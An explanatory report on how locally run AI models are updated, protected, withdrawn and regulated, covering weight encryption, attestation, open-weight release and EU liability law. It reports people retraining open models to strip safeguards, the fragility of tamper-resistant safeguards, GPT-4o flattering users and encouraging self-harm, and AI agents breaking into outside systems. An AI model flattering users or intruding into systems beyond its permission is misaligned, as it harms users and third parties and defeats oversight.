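In 2025, Willison noticed that an Ollama tag had started pointing to a different model after the Chinese company DeepSeek updated R1. The tag "deepseek-r1:8b" fetched a model built on Llama one week and one built on Alibaba's Qwen3 the next. An older copy of the library page, Ollama's *deepseek r1:671b fp16*, shows that the tag used to refer to the Llama version. Ollama described the change as a "minor version upgrade", although an adapter trained for the old model would have been useless with the new one.

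People who already had the old model kept it. On its page, Ollama told them to run the pull command again if they wanted the new version. A company that set up ten laptops before the change and ten after could therefore have had two different models under one name. A longer tag, deepseek-r1:8b-0528-qwen3-q8_0, would have made the difference visible.

Even a detailed tag can retrieve the wrong version of a model. In a forum thread called *Site problem for ollama pull*, a user requested the 8-bit file from a repository named for version 6 of a model and got version 5. Another person confirmed the mistake by comparing digests in the manifests, without downloading the 36.9 GB files. Users can make the same check on installed models because Ollama lists each one's digest.

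Someone who wants to try a new version without losing the old one can first copy the old one under another name. Llama.cpp, another program for running local models, used to make it easier to lose a file by accident. According to Docker's *Llama.cpp Gets an Upgrade*, if a publisher put a new version at the same web address, llama.cpp deleted the old file before downloading the new one, so a failed download could leave the user with neither.

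### What other people can still change

On macOS and Windows, Ollama automatically downloads updates to its own program and installs them when the user clicks "Restart to update". On Linux, the user has to run the installer again. A stand-alone Mac version does not update automatically.

A new version of the program that runs a model can change the model's answers even though the weights are the same. For example, Ollama gives models a context window of 4,096 tokens by default. If a later version halved this, a model that used to read a 3,000-token article in full would miss about a third of it. Users can prevent this by setting the context length themselves.

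The chat template, the text that marks where the user's message ends and the model's answer should begin, can also change. A mistake in it can make a good model give poor answers. Unsloth, a company that repackages models, re-uploaded its DeepSeek-R1-0528 files with a corrected template and support for calling tools. Anyone who had already downloaded the files kept the faulty template until they fetched the new ones or corrected it themselves.

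| Part | Who can publish a new version | When an existing copy changes |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The developer, or anyone who repackages the model | When the user pulls the model again |
| Chat template | The developer or repackager | When the user pulls again or writes a new template |
| System message, temperature and adapter | The user; a publisher can supply defaults | When the user edits them or pulls new defaults |
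| Program | Ollama | After a restart on macOS and Windows, or a manual update |

Ollama also offers models that run on its servers, and the user has no copy of those. Someone who wants only local models can turn off the cloud features with one setting.

### What a publisher can take back

A publisher can delete a model's download page, but people who already have the file can keep using it. DeepSeek released R1's weights under the MIT License, which lets anyone use, change and share them and has no expiry date. DeepSeek could choose stricter terms for its next model, but people who received R1 under the MIT License would keep their permissions. They could also put R1 back online if DeepSeek removed it.

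Some licences give publishers more legal rights over copies that users have downloaded. Meta's Llama licences end if a user breaks their terms, and the user must then delete the model. But Meta can't delete the user's copy remotely, so to enforce this term it would have to find the user and perhaps go to court.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a hosted model. Outside testers found that the new version flattered people excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous one. OpenAI couldn't have reversed an update this way with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

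OpenAI could still publish a corrected version of an open model, but Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a correction reaches only those who choose to adopt it. When the model is part of somebody else's app, the developer has to adopt the fix and users have to install the new version of the app. If 60% of app developers adopt the fix and 80% of their users install the new version, the fix reaches only 48% of users.

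After a model is released, websites that host it, such as Hugging Face, can still remove the file or require people to identify themselves before downloading it. This slows the spread of new copies but doesn't affect copies people already have. Tse and colleagues also note that people who upload modified versions often leave out the original restrictions on use.

### Models that companies put in apps but don't publish

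Many companies ship apps containing a model they don't mean to give away. A bank's app, for example, may use one to read identity cards. If someone copies the weights out of the app, the company can't update or disable that copy, and a competitor may benefit from the training without paying for it.

*Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) examined 46,753 popular Android apps from American and Chinese app stores. It found on-device machine learning in 1,468 of them, of which 602 (41%) stored their models without encryption. By its count, 66% of the apps that used encryption still exposed their models while running. App developers often buy models from the same suppliers, and 18 models turned up in 347 apps, so one leak could affect many companies.

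*A First Look at On-device Models in iOS Apps* (2023) found similar weaknesses on iPhones. App developers had obfuscated only 10.63% of the models, or disguised them to make them harder to understand. This figure isn't comparable with Sun's, because Sun and colleagues didn't count obfuscation as protection, reasoning that people can reuse a model without understanding it.

Apple also leaves some of its own models readable. In *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026) collected 1,137 model files from Apple's operating systems, mainly for small tasks such as sorting text messages and predicting when a battery will finish charging. The weights were unencrypted in 368 of them (32%). The files include duplicates, since Apple often puts the same file on iPhones, iPads and Apple TVs. The count of unencrypted files may also be somewhat too high, because the test for readable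 weights accepted some data that might not have been weights.

A company may reasonably leave a battery model unencrypted because the model would be worth little to a competitor. Agyemang and colleagues reported three other problems to Apple, including a crash, and Apple replied that none crossed a security boundary.

There is much less evidence about desktop applications. Only 17 of the Apple files came from the Mac system image, and the two app surveys covered phones.

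### Encryption and trusted hardware

Encryption at rest means storing the weights in scrambled form and decrypting them with a key when the app needs the model. Decryption is fast, taking 0.9 seconds for 8 GB of weights on the test board used in *TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025). But a processor can't normally calculate with encrypted weights, so a readable copy is in memory while the model runs. Encryption at rest therefore relies on the operating system to keep everyone else out of that memory. *FlexServe* (2026) describes this reliance as a weak point, because the core of a phone's operating system contains a great deal of code and is prone to bugs.

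The app also has to keep the key safe. Most phones have special hardware for this, but many app developers don't use it. *KeyDroid* (Blessing, Anderson and Beresford, 2025) analysed 490,119 Android apps. Of the apps that handled sensitive data, according to their developers, 56.3% did not use the hardware, and only 5.03% used the strongest form, a security chip separate from the main processor. The study covered keys for all purposes, so the figures for keys that protect AI models could be different.

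A trusted execution environment also protects the weights while the model is running. Many phones have one called TrustZone, designed by the chip company Arm. It reserves part of the memory for a small, separate operating system, and the phone's ordinary software can't read that part.

Language models are poorly suited to TrustZone because they are so large. In tests by Wang and colleagues, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model needed 8.4 GB of memory, and phones have at most about 24 GB. Reserving that memory on demand and loading the model delayed the start by 11.6 seconds. Without the AI processor, which normally belongs to the unprotected side, the model took another 164 seconds to read a 512-token prompt.

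Wang and colleagues built a faster system, TZ-LLM. It starts computing with the first parts of the model while it is still decrypting the rest, and the protected side can temporarily use the AI processor. Compared with a similar system without protection, TZ-LLM took 5.2% to 28.3% longer on average to produce the first token, depending on the model and task, and generated text 1.3% to 4.9% more slowly. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) measured a 4% to 8% loss in throughput for comparable protection on server chips.

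TZ-LLM works only if the hardware, the small operating system and the inference runtime are secure. The threats Wang and colleagues considered do not include physical attacks on the memory or attacks that use side effects of the calculation to reveal secrets.

Other designs protect only part of the model, which takes less protected memory. Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting On-Device AI Inference*, describe several in a review of 71 works. In one approach, the vendor shuffles the weights so that the file is useless without authorisation. If W is a weight matrix and P is a secret reordering, the vendor stores WP instead of W. The protected hardware reorders the input x to match, and the model computes

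(WP)(P⁻¹x) = Wx,

which is the correct result. The protected hardware has little to do, but most of the calculation happens outside it. Wang and colleagues cite research that found weaknesses in several designs of this partial kind.

In their review, Tsiatsikas and colleagues found that about half of the proposed defences address model theft, compared with about a quarter of the attack papers. About a third of the attack papers concern inputs that trick a model into giving wrong answers, but the review found no papers on defending against them. Researchers seem to have put more effort into protecting vendors' property than into protecting users from a model that someone has tricked.

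### What remote attestation adds

With remote attestation, a vendor can check a device before giving it access to the weights. In a typical design, the vendor's server sends the device a random number so that an old response can't be reused, as in Chrome's update checks. The device's protected hardware hashes the running software and signs the hash together with that number. If the hash matches approved software, the server sends the key that decrypts the weights. One system in the review by Tsiatsikas and colleagues uses two signed statements, one about the device and one about the model.

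The vendor has to trust the hardware maker's signing keys and its own list of approved software. An approved program with an undiscovered flaw would still pass the check. The check also requires an internet connection, and people with old phones or modified operating systems may lose the feature.

A vendor can't use attestation to take back weights that have already leaked. It could get closer to a recall by sending keys that expire. With a 30-day key, every device would have to pass the attestation check once a month, and the vendor could disable the model by refusing to renew the key. But a working device on a ship without internet access would also lose its model after a month, so expiring keys would remove one of the main advantages of running a model locally, the ability to use it offline.

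### The case for structured access

Shevlane (2022) argues in *Structured Access* that developers should let people use powerful models without giving them the files. The developer sets rules for using the model and prevents users from altering or copying it to get around those rules. Time-limited licence keys and similar measures can do some of this on a user's own machine, but Shevlane calls local control "an uphill struggle". On a hosted service, the developer can watch for misuse, block a customer, or withdraw a capability that turns out to be dangerous.

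Shevlane's argument starts from the fact that a developer can't divide a model's weights into a part for good uses and a part for bad ones. Ordinary confidential information is easier to divide. A hospital, for example, can share one part of a patient's record and keep the rest private. Microsoft researchers ran into this problem with DialoGPT, a chatbot that often wrote offensive things. They published the model but left out the code it needed to produce text. The model was unusable without that code, but users who found a replacement online got the whole chatbot, including its tendency to write offensive things.

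An update channel to a local model offers some of the same benefits. For example, Google can replace a faulty Gemini Nano on phones that are online, but it has few ways to notice misuse.

Structured access also gives AI companies a lot of power, as Shevlane acknowledges. One reply is that governments or independent bodies could decide who gets access to what. Another is that open release spreads power less evenly than it seems to. Each user can run the model but has no say in how others use it, and people who are already powerful may gain the most. Shevlane compares this to making handcuffs widely available, which doesn't give everyone the power to arrest people. Handcuffs help the police make arrests because the police have the legal authority to use them.

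These are good points about misuse, but they do little to help a small company whose product depends on a model the vendor decides to withdraw. Unless a rule requires notice or continued access, the company has to accept the decision.

### The case for open weights

A company that has its own copy of the weights can keep using them if the publisher goes bankrupt or ends support, as Apple did for developers' adapters. It can also test a new model for as long as it likes before switching. Hospitals can run the model on site when patient data can't leave the premises, and developers can train it further in languages that large companies neglect.

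Open weights also help people find out whether a model is safe. Outside researchers can check a developer's claims and study the model's internal workings, which hosted services rarely allow. Casper and colleagues, who are mainly concerned with managing the risks, give the example of DeepSeek R1, whose release let independent researchers do safety research on a model close to the best of its time. Tse and colleagues add that security teams can run open models on their own machines, without depending on a few suppliers.

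Releasing a model openly doesn't always remove a single point of failure. If hundreds of apps use the same open model, they all have its faults. A hosted provider could correct a fault for all of them at once, but with an open model each developer has to install the correction separately.

According to Casper and colleagues, modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. They also report that people have retrained thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards. The developers can't see who is using these versions or cut off access to them.

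### Safeguards meant to survive modification

Open release would be much safer if safeguards stayed in place when someone altered the weights, but so far they mostly don't. Researchers who propose such safeguards often report that these safeguards withstand further training on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. Casper and colleagues found that even the best held up for only several hundred training steps when other teams tested them. Safeguards that lasted longer tended to damage the model's general knowledge and the quality of its writing.

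Leaving dangerous material out of the original training data has worked better. In one experiment that Casper and colleagues describe, the filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as the training, and the resulting model knew much less about biological threats. However, the filter also removed many harmless documents, and the model could still answer dangerous questions when given a textbook or scientific paper containing the answer. Some filtered models have withstood thousands of steps of further training. Filtering seems to work for whole fields of science but not for general tendencies such as toxic language, and one attempt to apply it to gpt-oss had little effect.

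Casper and colleagues doubt that even thousands of training steps are much of an obstacle, since that much training may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. They know of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer reported testing it against harmful retraining before release. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) also urges developers to build safeguards into their models, but calls the available methods "early-stage and technically demanding".

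Tse and colleagues therefore put most of their checks before release. They want developers to test the most dangerous version that a well-funded group could make from the weights, and to set lower limits on dangerous abilities than they would for a hosted model. A risky model would go to selected testers first. Z.AI, the Chinese company that helped write the framework, says it did this with GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Security partners tested the model under controlled conditions, then Z.AI gave more people access through a hosted service, and finally it published the weights.

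A vendor could also put most of a model on the user's device and keep a few layers on its own server. The vendor could then stop the model by turning off the server. However, the device and the server would have to exchange data for every token. If each exchange took 50 milliseconds, the exchanges would add 10 seconds to a 200-token answer. Casper and colleagues add that researchers don't yet know how hard it would be for someone to reconstruct the missing layers.

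The case for open weights seems strong for the small models that run on phones. Tse and colleagues recommend judging a release by how much it adds to what people can already get, and applying lighter checks to models well behind the leading ones. A new model with 4 billion parameters usually adds little, because people can already download many others of that size. Keeping it behind an update channel would help users get fixes but prevent very little misuse. For a model more capable than anything already available, starting with a hosted service is safer, because the developer can still publish the weights later.

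## Legal duties tied to the power to update

In the EU, a vendor that can still update a product has more legal responsibility for it than one that can't. The main rules are in *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, which lets people claim compensation for harm from a defective product without proving that the manufacturer was careless. Software counts as a product, including AI systems and programs that a company gives away as part of its business.

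The directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and a 1985 directive still covers older ones. In October, ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) still gave 9 December as the deadline for governments to write the new rules into national law.

### What counts as control

A manufacturer has control over a product if it "has the ability to supply software updates or upgrades", either itself or through another company. It doesn't need to have supplied any. By this definition, Google controls Gemini Nano on a customer's phone even in a year when it doesn't update the model.

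A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. It loses this defence if it had control and the defect came from its software, an update, a substantial modification, a connected service that the product needs, or the lack of an update necessary for safety.

Control over updates also changes the date courts use when they judge a product's safety. They ask how much safety the public could expect when the product left the manufacturer's control. A kettle leaves that control when the manufacturer sells it, but a phone that the vendor still updates in 2031 is judged by the expectations of 2031 or later. By then, people may expect much more of an AI assistant.

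The directive doesn't oblige anyone to supply updates, but a manufacturer that controls a product may have to pay compensation if someone is hurt because it didn't supply a safety update. If the manufacturer did supply one and the injured person negligently failed to install it, a court can reduce or refuse compensation. Releasing a better version doesn't by itself prove that the old one was defective, so vendors can fix a model without admitting liability.

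### An assistant that becomes unsafe after an update

Suppose someone buys a phone in March 2027 with an on-device assistant that can read medicine labels from photographs. It works well until July 2028, when the vendor replaces the base model. The new model often misses decimal points. A parent asks how much of a medicine to give a child, and the assistant answers 25 ml instead of 2.5 ml. The child ends up in hospital.

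The directive covers physical injury, and the vendor could have foreseen that parents would use the assistant this way. A notice that AI can make mistakes wouldn't by itself make a defective product safe. The vendor also can't rely on the assistant having been safe in 2027, because its own update introduced the fault.

Proving this could be difficult, since the vendor may have replaced the model again before the case reaches court. But once the parent has shown that the claim is plausible, the court can order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence, such as its test results. If the vendor doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. If the case is still too technical for the parent to prove, the parent only has to show that a defect was likely.

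The vendor probably could not defend itself by arguing that nobody could have discovered the fault at the time, because a test on a few hundred medicine labels would have revealed it.

A better defence is that the wrong dose was information, which the directive doesn't treat as a product. A reader was injured after following an Austrian newspaper column that said to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, rather than minutes. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice held that the bad advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. A vendor could compare its assistant's answer to the column. But the directive names AI systems as products, and its preamble holds manufacturers responsible for harmful behaviour that a product develops unexpectedly. The parent seems to have the stronger case, although courts haven't yet decided one like it.

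If the assistant misreads an electricity bill and the owner pays ten times too much, the directive offers no compensation, because it doesn't cover purely financial losses. It also doesn't cover discrimination or breaches of privacy on their own. Claims under it over Apple's false news alerts would probably have failed too.

If an independent app used the phone's built-in model to read the label, the parent could probably claim against both the app's developer and the phone's vendor. The developer arguably consented to the vendor's updates by building on the vendor's model. It could therefore be liable for a change it could not refuse, and would then have to try to recover the money from the vendor.

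The directive is less clear about a phone sold in 2025 that gets a new model in 2028. Under its preamble, if an update substantially modifies a product, the product counts as newly supplied on the date of the update. A large enough change might therefore bring an old phone under the new rules. Such a change would also restart the ten-year period in which people can claim, which ordinary updates don't do.

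The European Commission also proposed a separate directive on AI liability, but withdrew it in 2025. In October 2026, Socialists and Greens in the European Parliament wanted to revive it, while a leading centre-right member said the existing AI Act was enough, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

### Automatic security updates

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) requires updates and sets security standards for connected hardware and software sold in the EU. Most of it applies from 11 December 2027, according to the encyclopedia entry *Cyber Resilience Act*. The duty to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw applies earlier, from 11 September 2026.

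The annex reproduced by Prighter requires automatic security updates to be on by default where they are suitable for the product. Users must have an easy way to opt out and be able to postpone updates temporarily. In the preamble, the European Union (2024) adds that manufacturers should let users approve installation as a final step.

Manufacturers generally have to fix security flaws for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. They must provide the fixes free of charge and, where technically feasible, separately from new features.

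This last rule could matter a great deal for on-device AI. A model retrained to resist prompt injection might count as a security update, but a model that writes nicer summaries doesn't, so the Act gives a vendor no reason to install the second one automatically. If a vendor puts both improvements into the same weights, it can't easily separate them, and users who want the protection have to accept the new style too. Apple could more easily separate its model from the iOS security fixes that arrive with it, but could argue that the two depend on each other.

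The opt-out applies to security updates, so it doesn't give people a general right to refuse a new AI model. The argument for such a right still depends mainly on the ePrivacy rules that Hanff cited against Chrome.

### Changes that consumers didn't ask for

The EU's Digital Content Directive of 2019 requires companies to supply the updates, including security updates, that keep a digital product as good as the contract promised. A company can make other changes during the contract only if the contract allows them and gives a valid reason. The company must also explain the change clearly and make it at no extra cost to the consumer.

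If an update makes the product noticeably worse for the consumer, the company must give notice in advance, and the consumer can end the contract within 30 days. For example, suppose a writing app with an on-device model costs €60 a year. If the developer switches after three months to a model that no longer handles Portuguese, a Portuguese customer could cancel and get back €45 for the remaining nine months.

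The customer loses this right to cancel if the developer lets them keep the old version at no extra cost and that version still works as promised. This gives developers a reason to offer versions that stay unchanged, which vendors of built-in models generally don't.

The directive has large gaps, however. It can cover a free program if the user provides personal data in return, but cancelling the contract for a free browser achieves little more than uninstalling it. If the model comes with a phone, a different directive on the sale of goods usually applies, which also requires updates but has no similar rule on unwanted changes. Neither directive protects businesses, so the developers who lost their custom adapters when Apple released iOS 27 couldn't have relied on either.

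### Substantial modification under the AI Act

The AI Act's strictest rules apply to high-risk systems. Examples in the European Commission's *AI Act* include software that sorts job applications or scores exams. These rules were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them with an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review. Leaseurope gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products such as machinery.

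The provider of a high-risk system must assess it against the Act's requirements before selling it, and again after any substantial modification. A substantial modification is a later change that the provider didn't plan for in the initial assessment and that affects whether the system meets the requirements. A change to the system's intended purpose also counts.

A button that summarises news articles isn't high-risk, so Google can replace the model behind it without a new assessment. But if a recruitment app uses the phone's built-in model to rank job applications, and the vendor replaces that model every month, the app's provider might need 12 assessments a year. The provider could reduce that number by planning for updates in the first assessment, with a fixed set of tests for each new model. Supplying its own model and deciding when to change it would probably be simpler.

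Providers of high-risk systems must also immediately correct, withdraw from sale, disable or recall a system if they have reason to believe it breaks the rules. An update channel makes this much easier. The recruitment app's provider can't repair the phone's model, but it can turn off the ranking feature with a flag.

### What it would mean to recall a model

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, and *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that the July amendments didn't roll back anything already in force. The Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

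The European Commission can also ask a provider to recall a model. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, reports that on 11 September, after AI agents from OpenAI had broken into outside systems, a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models."

Phone-sized models can be general-purpose models too. In 2025, the Commission suggested a threshold of 10²³ training operations for models that generate language. A common estimate of the operations needed is 6 × parameters × training tokens. A model with 4 billion parameters would reach the threshold after

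10²³ / (6 × 4 × 10⁹) ≈ 4.2 × 10¹² tokens,

or about 4 trillion. Google doesn't publish the figure for Gemini Nano, but Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models, some of them about this size, on roughly 36 trillion. That is still far below the 10²⁵ operations at which the Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk, so the Commission is unlikely to start with a phone's summariser.

As of 6 December 2026, the EU had sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic but hadn't opened a formal investigation, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Investigations could begin in December or January and would concern the companies' agents, which ran on the companies' own systems.

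The Act defines recalling an AI system as getting it back, taking it out of service or disabling it, but has no separate definition for models. If the Commission asked Google to recall one version of Gemini Nano, Google could delete the file, turn off the features that use it, or replace it with another version. Replacing it would be the least disruptive, but the Commission would need to check that the new version fixed the problem. The Commission would also have to rely largely on Google's count of the devices reached, which would exclude offline phones.

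For an open-weight model, a recall request would in practice be a withdrawal, because the publisher can't take back existing copies.

Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model normally becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Removing a model's safeguards takes far less, so the person who does it may have no duties as a model provider.

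### Tesla's Autopilot recall

Car regulators have more experience with recalls carried out by remote update. On 12 December 2023, Tesla recalled every car in the United States with Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, whose AI runs on a computer in the car. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, had been investigating Autopilot since August 2021, and Tesla issued the recall after discussions with the agency.

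NHTSA examined roughly 1,000 crashes and concluded that Autopilot gave drivers a false sense of security, according to ABC 17 News' *Safety regulator probing whether Tesla’s recall of 2 million vehicles with Autopilot*. At least 13 of the crashes it investigated were fatal, IoT World Today's *Tesla Faces New Probe Into Autopilot Recall* reported. Tesla wrote in its description of the defect, which NHTSA quotes, that the system's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse."

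Tesla sent the remedy over the air. The update added checks when drivers turned on Autosteer, the steering function, and further checks when they used it away from motorways or approached traffic lights. Drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention would eventually lose access to Autosteer, according to Teslarati.

The recall was very successful at delivering the software update. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 cars (98.8%) had received it by January 2026.

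It is much less clear that the update solved the problem. In April 2024, NHTSA closed the original investigation and opened another into whether the remedy was adequate. NHTSA had identified at least 20 crashes involving cars with the update, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024). When it tested cars with the driver-monitoring camera covered, it found no difference in when the warnings began.

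The 20 crashes alone don't show that the update failed. With 2 million cars on the road, some would have crashed even if the update had prevented most cases of misuse. A fair comparison would need the number of miles people drove with Autopilot before and after it. The camera test is stronger evidence, but only about what happens when the camera can't see the driver.

NHTSA also objected that part of the remedy was optional and that drivers could reverse it. This complicates the argument for letting users refuse updates, because a driver who turns off a safety check also puts other people at risk. The argument is much stronger when the update is a new model for summarising emails.

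According to Auto Dealer Today, NHTSA wanted to know why Tesla's recall did not include other changes the company had made that seemed to address the same concerns. A manufacturer that can change its cars at any time can fix a defect without calling it one, so owners and regulators may not learn that it existed.

NHTSA doesn't seem to have announced the outcome of this second investigation. It has closed other Tesla cases after remote fixes. In April 2026, it ended an investigation into a feature that moves a car around a parking area by phone, after Tesla had released six updates, according to NTD's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla’s Remote-Driving Feature, Citing Low Risk* (2026). In June, it closed one into the loss of power steering in about 376,000 cars, which Quartz (2026) reports Tesla had also repaired remotely. It is harder to measure whether drivers are paying more attention than whether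 power steering works, and regulators would have a similar difficulty with an AI assistant that people trusted too much.

### Approval before an update

UN Regulation 156, which the EU and many other countries apply to new vehicles, involves regulators earlier. A manufacturer must show that it has a safe process for managing software updates, and it must renew its certificate for that process at least every three years. Before each update, it checks whether the change affects anything the authorities approved, such as the steering or brakes. If so, it may need a new or extended approval before sending the update.

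The manufacturer also has to record which vehicles will receive the update and what software they already have. Where the software affects an approved system, the car stores an identification number that an inspector can read. The manufacturer must tell drivers what an update is for and what it will change. If an over-the-air update fails, the car has to return to the earlier version or enter a safe state.

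The United States doesn't apply this regulation. Manufacturers there certify their own cars, and NHTSA usually intervenes after a problem appears. Prior approval might not have prevented the trouble with Autopilot, though, because an authority can test whether a warning appears on time but may not be able to predict how drivers will behave after months of using the system.

Approving every model update this way would be too slow for browsers and phones, which may need an urgent fix within hours, but the record-keeping would be easier to adopt. If each vendor kept a list of its model versions, the devices that received them and the reason for each change, people with a claim like the parent's could find out which model gave the wrong answer.

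### Whether the law encourages vendors to give up control

A vendor might reasonably conclude that having no update channel is safer. The table shows how keeping one affects the vendor's position under the Product Liability Directive.

| Situation | Vendor can still update the model | Vendor can't update the model |
|---|---|---|
| An update from the vendor makes it unsafe | Liable | Can't happen |
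| It was unsafe from the start | Liable | Liable, unless the release was non-commercial open source |
| Someone discovers a security flaw years later | Liable for harm if it didn't supply a necessary fix | Liable only if the model was already defective when it left the vendor's control |
| Public expectations of safety rise | Courts apply the later standard | Courts apply the standard at release |
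| Another company substantially modifies it and sells it | Liable too if it agreed to the change | The other company is liable for the change |

Giving up control over updates therefore has some legal advantages, but fewer than first appear. Many faults are in a model's weights from the day of release. The vendor remains liable for those and, because it can no longer fix them, may face more claims.

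The Cyber Resilience Act largely prevents vendors from avoiding liability by shutting down their update channels early, since a company that sells software in the EU generally has to supply security fixes for five years. But claims under the Product Liability Directive can arise for ten years. For a phone that went on sale in 2028, the duty to supply updates might end in 2033 and the liability in 2038. During those last five years, a vendor with a working update channel could be liable for a missing security fix, so it would have a reason to shut the channel down. Doing so might not protect the vendor, because a court could decide that it could still supply updates if it was able to restart its servers.

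Open-weight developers face less liability because the directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. If a company then builds such a model into a paid app, the company is liable for defects and the developer isn't. The exemption seems fair for a university that publishes a small model. It is harder to justify for a large company that releases weights to attract customers to its other services, and a court might well treat that release as commercial.

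A 2024 California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of the most powerful models to be able to shut them down. Open-source developers objected that nobody could shut down copies on other people's computers. The bill's author then narrowed the duty to models under the developer's control. This made compliance possible, but it also let developers avoid the duty by releasing the weights. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

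Liability is unlikely to outweigh the commercial value of an update channel for companies like Google and Apple, which need it for new features as well as repairs. The law is more likely to affect which updates they send. A substantial modification can restart the period for claims, require a new assessment of a high-risk system, or bring an old product under newer rules. A cautious vendor might therefore stop sending new models to older phones but continue sending security fixes. Owners who want the latest features would not get them, but those happy with the old model's summaries might prefer this.
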